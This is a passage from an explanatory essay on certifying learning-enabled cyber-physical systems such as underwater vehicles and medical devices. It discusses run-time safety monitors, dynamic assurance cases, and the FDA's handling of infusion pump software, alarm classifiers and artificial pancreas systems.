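To calibrate a monitor, Ruchkin and colleagues needed examples in which they knew whether the assumption had held. They can know this in a simulator but not on the ocean floor. If the water is murkier than in any of the calibration data, the monitor may become unreliable just when the perception network does. Calibration is then one more assumption made before deployment. The researchers name monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a longer-term goal, but the added monitors would probably rest on assumptions that need monitoring too.

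Lin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the monitor wait five steps after a forecast and then compare it with what happened. This works for forecasts of movement, but an obstacle that the sensors miss may go undetected until the collision. Their method excludes this case by assuming that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the map, the system's state and all obstacles. In the simulated hallway, the controller loses five LiDAR rays, but the monitor still receives the car's exact position. A real car that estimated its position from the same damaged LiDAR would not know its position exactly.

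Another objection is that a learned monitor brings back the problem it was meant to solve, since the predictors of Lin and colleagues are themselves neural networks. They reply, reasonably but incompletely, that the guarantee treats the predictor as a black box, so a poor predictor leads to a larger allowance and more false alarms but doesn't affect the long-run average. A certifier would not need to understand the predictor to accept that result. The objection applies less to the 2021 experiments, whose monitors used established methods of estimation and statistical testing.

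When Graydon and Holloway wrote the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they knew of little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence in a safety argument would give practitioners trustworthy results. They note that proponents usually offer one example in which the answer looks plausible. Ruchkin and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because they compared their figures with the outcomes of thousands of simulated runs. But they have not shown that an ordinary safety team could get the same results on a real vehicle.

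### When confidence falls

The position paper leaves open what the vehicle should do when the figure drops too low. Ideally, it would restore confidence or abort the mission before it is lost. To do that, it needs to know which assumption is in doubt, since moving to clearer water would help a blinded sonar but not a stuck fin. The separate monitors should help identify the cause.

Ruchkin and colleagues also leave open how far ahead their figure applies. It covers assumptions up to the present and may be a poor guide to the next half minute. Cleaveland, Sokolsky, Lee and colleagues (2023) partly address this in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. Before deployment, they divide the possible states into cells and compute, for each cell and control command, the lowest probability of staying safe for a set time. During operation, the monitor estimates the current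 state and looks up the corresponding probability. Their proof that these probabilities are not too high depends on the model being conservative and the state estimates being calibrated. They tested the method on simulated water tanks.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 agenda paper by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, covers the response in more detail. It discusses vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, and recommends an established design called Simplex. A capable learned controller normally operates the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over, for example by braking or hovering, when a monitor finds that the safety conditions no longer hold. However, switching controllers will not reveal the rock if both depend on the same blinded sonar.

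### A certifier who decides more than once

Lee's project at the University of Pennsylvania describes an assurance case that includes such monitoring as one "with dynamic evidence". Some of the evidence, especially about the environment, does not exist until the system is in use. The project aims to evaluate that evidence during operation and incorporate it into the overall safety argument.

The implications for certifiers are not in the project description, but some can be inferred. At present, a certifier reads a finished case and decides once. A case with dynamic evidence would be incomplete when submitted, so the certifier would have to judge the rules for completing it: which assumptions the system monitors, how often each monitor errs, how low confidence may fall and what happens then. Approval would become conditional. For instance, the underwater vehicle might be allowed to continue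 its mission only while confidence stays above 0.9. The certifier would also have to assess the monitors and the fallback controller, so the work before deployment might well grow.

Other researchers have proposed similar ideas. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, point out that a system that keeps learning or adapting in operation can invalidate an assurance case a certifier has already accepted. They want a computable measure of assurance so that someone can intervene when it falls too low during a mission. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) covers design, operation and a third stage in which engineers update the assurance case as the system evolves.

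Zheng and colleagues go furthest, proposing continuous assurance cases in which evidence from operation can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. They call certification based solely on a snapshot before deployment "poorly matched to the lifecycle of these systems", because developers update the models, environments change and new interactions break old assumptions. For example, a change in the environment might leave a vehicle safe but invalidate the tests behind an alarm threshold, while a new component that meets the old one's specification might need only a local check. The proposal extends the 2021 position paper's idea from a single mission to the whole life of a product. Ruchkin is an author of this paper but Lee is not, so it is not evidence of Lee's own view.

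Zheng and colleagues write that proofs, statistics and field observations "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score", whereas the position paper sets out to produce one. The two approaches are compatible if they serve different users. A vehicle that has to decide within seconds whether to abort needs a single score, but a certifier needs to see what went into it, because a score of 0.81 could mean that four assumptions are each slightly doubtful or that three are certain and one is failing. The certifier also needs rules for how much contrary evidence from the field should overturn a claim, which Zheng and colleagues list among the problems still to solve.

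## What does Lee's position imply for medical devices and the FDA?

Lee was interested in certifying systems in stages long before his group proposed run-time monitors. In June 2005 he organised a workshop in Philadelphia on medical device software, supported by the FDA and other agencies. About a hundred researchers, clinicians, manufacturers and officials took part. *MCPS* (Lee 2019), a set of slides on medical cyber-physical systems, summarises the workshop's roadmap. The participants hoped to understand the certification process within two years, have metrics for assurance and certification within five, and reach "incremental certification" within ten.

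Lee does not define that last term in the slides. A 2009 NITRD report on the workshop suggests what the term meant. NITRD is the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, and its report calls for research on the "incremental certified composition of certified components". If a hospital connects a certified pump to a certified oxygen monitor, the two certificates do not show that the pair is safe together. Ideally, a certifier could examine the connection without certifying both devices again. So the concern in 2005 was devices that hospitals link together, and software that learns became a concern later.

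### A reference model for infusion pumps

In 2007 Lee's group and the FDA began the Generic Infusion Pump project. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) set out the method. Lee was one of its five authors, and two others worked at the FDA. The five complained that existing standards examined how a company developed its software but not the software itself. The FDA similarly says, on its page about pump software research, that assessing the development process gives only indirect insight into the result.

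Their example was a pump that gives pain medication at a steady background rate and adds an extra dose when the patient presses a button. The researchers first collected requirements from experts, pump patents and studies of known hazards. They then modeled the pump as a set of simple state machines and looked for violations of the safety properties with a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. They planned to generate test sequences from the verified model and run them on each manufacturer's software. A manufacturer could include the results in its submission to the FDA.

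The requirements are precise enough to check. The pump may give an extra dose only if the total stays within the maximum and enough time has passed since the last one. If a sensor detects an air bubble, the pump has to stop before the bubble reaches the patient:

T < V / (S + τS)

Here T is the time within which the pump must stop, V is the volume of the tubing, S is the pump's top speed and τ is the tolerance on that speed. With invented numbers, if the tubing holds 1 millilitre and the pump delivers at most 5 millilitres a minute, give or take 10%, the pump must stop in under 11 seconds.

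If a neural network chose the doses, engineers could still check the maximum dose and the minimum delay between doses, but these checks would not show whether the network had picked the right dose within those limits.

The group also changed its view of completeness. Arney and colleagues thought the best way to show that a list of requirements was complete was to build a working system from it, because building it would expose the gaps. This is reasonable for a pump with written logic. But a learned component can work well for months without anyone discovering which requirement is missing, and by 2020 Lee and his co-authors were treating this problem as a serious objection.

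The project did not let manufacturers bypass the regulator. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* describes its models as for academic research only and states that regulated companies remain responsible for verifying their own products.

### How assurance cases entered pump reviews

The FDA had a practical reason to want better evidence. According to its *White Paper* (2010), it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The FDA traced many of the problems to design and engineering. In one case, a pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros.

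The FDA launched its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative in April 2010, although Lee dates it to 2017 in his slides. The FDA published draft guidance for manufacturers on 23 April 2010 and the final version on 2 December 2014. In the final guidance, it recommends that manufacturers submit their evidence as a safety assurance case. Kaur and colleagues were therefore right that the FDA allows assurance cases, but manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

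Between the draft and the final version, the FDA tried assurance cases on 30 submissions. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page reports that more pumps won clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew. Manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but the FDA's review time did not change significantly. These results suggest that both sides could work with the format. They do not show that the pumps were safer, since the FDA reports no figures from the pilot on harm to patients.

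It is hard to tell how much Lee contributed to this change. The FDA names the University of Pennsylvania as a collaborator on the pump models and lists papers from 2007 and 2011 that its staff wrote with him. He and the FDA's Paul Jones also led a session on device errors, according to the *Final Report on the 2014 CPS Medical Devices Workshop*. But the guidance's reading list on assurance cases includes nothing by Lee's group. *Challenges in the Regulatory Approval of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2011), which he co-wrote, recommends using assurance cases to organise evidence for regulators, but it appeared a year after the FDA's draft.

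The FDA's 2014 guidance fits Lee's later ideas well, considering its age. The agency accepts arguments that are "deterministic, probabilistic, or qualitative", so a manufacturer could in principle offer a measured error rate when proof is impossible. It asks manufacturers to maintain the case for the life of the pump, and its reviewers use data from pumps already on the market to check whether the arguments hold. It also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete.

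However, the FDA wrote the guidance for conventional software. It lists memory leaks and failed updates among the software causes of hazards, but not training data that leave out patients like the one using the pump. The guidance also mainly concerns the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market and raises no different questions of safety. A pump that replaces its dosing formula with a neural network might well raise different questions. The FDA warns that a change of technology can rule out the 510(k) route, so that the manufacturer needs full premarket approval.

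### Big thin data

In his 2019 talk, at a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, Lee argued that medicine has a particular problem with data. Developers want "deep data", meaning a good sample of the ways patients vary, but they have "big thin data", meaning many records that sample this variation poorly. A sensor that reads glucose every five minutes produces over 100,000 readings a year from one person, but these reveal little about how anyone else responds to insulin, and may not even reveal how the same person responds during an illness.

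He lists further obstacles to learned software that advises clinicians: faulty readings, bias, privacy, and "dataset shifts", where a system is used on patients who differ from those in its training data, for instance because they also have other diseases. He also lists certifiability, which he calls a regulatory challenge. The slides don't rank these obstacles, but a lack of data seems to contribute to several of them. If a developer has few records from a group of patients, bias against that group will be hard for the developer to detect and just as hard for a regulator to check.

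Lee proposes combining models with data because he considers neither sufficient alone. His main example is a study of 55 people with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps for about 30 days. The pump suggested a dose, which the patient could change. The researchers sorted the patients into four groups by how they responded. One group accepted the suggestion 92% of the time, while another accepted it 26% of the time and usually took more. The researchers then combined these learned behaviour patterns with a standard model of how the body handles glucose and used a model checker to calculate how often glucose would go too high or too low.

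This matters for certification because the patient is part of the closed loop. Proving that the pump always suggests a safe dose does little to show that a patient who overrides most suggestions will be safe. Adding the model also helps when data are limited, because decades of physiology research can supply some of what the records lack. But the groups were too small (two of the four had three patients or fewer) to support firm conclusions about how people in general behave.

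### What zero missed alarms can show

The slides also report a success with learned software in a task where a mistake could be fatal. Hospital monitors sound so many unnecessary alarms that nurses may stop responding. Lee co-authored *Reducing Pulse Oximetry False Alarms Without Missing Life-Threatening Events* (Nguyen, Jang and colleagues, 2018), which describes a classifier trained to silence false alarms for low blood oxygen. The data came from 551 hours of video and monitor recordings of 100 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Reviewers watched the video and classified each alarm as false, true but unimportant, or clinically significant, meaning that it led to treatment or a consultation. Of the 3,265 low-oxygen alarms, 81% were false.

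The classifier combines many simple classifiers, each of which can abstain and is trained with emphasis on the alarms that earlier ones got wrong. The training procedure limits how often they may label a true alarm false, and within that limit it minimizes unnecessary alarms and abstentions. When the combined classifier abstains, the alarm sounds as usual. This is a sensible design for a safety-critical task because an abstention leaves the hospital no worse off than it was without the classifier.

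The classifier silenced 23.12% of the false alarms and no clinically significant ones. Lee's slides give the figures as 413 of 1,786 alarms and describe the result as "100% sensitivity to actionable alarms". That is an accurate description of the sample, but zero misses in a sample do not mean a zero rate of misses. Suppose the classifier would silence a share p of significant alarms in the long run. If the alarms are independent, the chance of seeing no misses among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this a 5% chance is

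p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

so the result depends on n, the number of significant alarms. Nguyen and colleagues kept 2,318 alarms after removing those with too much missing data. Since 413 out of 1,786 is 23.12%, the 1,786 are probably just the false alarms, which leaves 532 true ones. Only some of those were clinically significant. Even if all 532 had been, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.56%, or one significant alarm in 178. With 100 significant alarms the limit would be 3%, and with 50 it would be 5.8%.

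Even these limits are optimistic, because alarms from the same child are not independent. The study is a fair example of big thin data, with thousands of alarms but only 100 children, all from one medical unit. A regulator would want to see the classifier work at other hospitals before accepting that it misses nothing.

The classifier could also delay genuine alarms. It uses readings from the 15 seconds after an alarm is triggered, so if the monitor stays quiet while it waits for a decision, every genuine alarm comes 15 seconds late. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for the same kind of delay, although they also cite clinical guidance that judging an alarm may take that long. A certifier would have to weigh these risks against the harm from alarms that tired nurses already ignore. The test used recorded alarms, so it could not measure whether nurses would respond better if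 there were fewer alarms.

### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

Unlike an alarm classifier, which only advises, an artificial pancreas acts on its own predictions, using continuous glucose readings to adjust a patient's insulin. This brings it closer to the systems that worry Lee most. In 2023, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues at the University of Virginia drafted part of an assurance case for an artificial pancreas in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. Lee was not involved, but they build on the modular pattern that he and his co-authors published in 2020.

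The top claim is that the learned controller is safe and effective in treating the patient. This claim has two parts: that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and that the network making those predictions is good enough. The argument for the network treats its development and deployment separately. It must be clear whether each claim concerns one patient or a whole population, because people differ in how strongly they respond to insulin.

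To support the claims about development, they trained a small network to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. Its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within their limit of 12. They then used formal verification to check whether the predictions respected basic physiology. For example, a large enough meal should raise glucose, and insulin should lower it. The network initially failed to satisfy any of the properties they checked.

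This is the most useful result in the paper, because a manufacturer that reported only the average error would have had an impressive figure for a network that had not learned how insulin works. Bagheri and colleagues then tightened the conditions by trial and error until some of the proofs succeeded. One property was that predicted glucose should exceed 200 half an hour after a certain meal. The network satisfied it when all earlier readings were exactly 180, but not when they could lie anywhere from 180 to 183. An assurance case built on the successful proofs they list would be valid but would leave out the patients who most need protection, because none of those proofs covers readings below 109 and the most immediate danger from too much insulin begins below 70.

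The data had the same weakness. A simulator produced 11,521 entries for each of 20 virtual patients, or about 230,000 in all, yet only 0.11% of the glucose readings were too low. Bagheri and colleagues accept that the data are unbalanced but still consider that they met their requirement to include patients with frequent low or high glucose, which seems generous. The simulated patients also included no elderly people and nobody over 118 kilograms.

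Regulators do accept some learned components. Bagheri and colleagues count four artificial pancreas systems with US or European authorization, all of which use some kind of data-driven algorithm. One of them, Control-IQ, predicts glucose with simple linear regression, which is not a black box. The obstacle Lee describes therefore depends on the kind of learned model a device uses.

### Software that changes after authorization

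Bagheri and colleagues leave the claim about deployment undeveloped, and ask how anyone could maintain an assurance case for a network that keeps learning. Lee raises a similar regulatory question in his 2019 slides, where he cites an FDA discussion paper from that year on modifications to medical software that uses machine learning. He doesn't say there what rule the FDA should adopt.

In its infusion pump guidance, the FDA expected most changes to a pump to be significant enough to need a new 510(k) submission. A company that updates its pump every few years can manage this, but one that retrains a glucose predictor every month would either be submitting constantly or leave patients with an outdated version.

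In the 2019 paper, the FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. For a glucose predictor, the plan might allow retraining on new patients' data if the new version is at least as accurate as the old one for every age group and never predicts that insulin will raise glucose.

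These plans resemble the dynamic assurance cases that Lee's group favours, but the two deal with different kinds of change. A change control plan applies when the manufacturer alters the software, whereas dataset shift can make a device unsafe even if the software stays the same. For example, if a patient starts taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, a glucose predictor that was accurate last week may no longer be.

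A run-time monitor could check whether the patient's glucose still responds to insulin as the model predicts. This would also suit the FDA's practice of using postmarket data to test a manufacturer's arguments. However, this use is inferred from the group's work on monitors for vehicles, and falling back safely is harder in medicine. An underwater vehicle can often abandon its mission when confidence in its predictions is low, but a device treating type 1 diabetes must still deliver some insulin because the patient cannot go without it for long. Bagheri and colleagues include a requirement that the controller "interrupt in a safe way" when it cannot guarantee trustworthy control. To certify such a device, the FDA would need evidence that the device's simpler fallback treatment is also safe for that patient, possibly for hours and while the patient is asleep.
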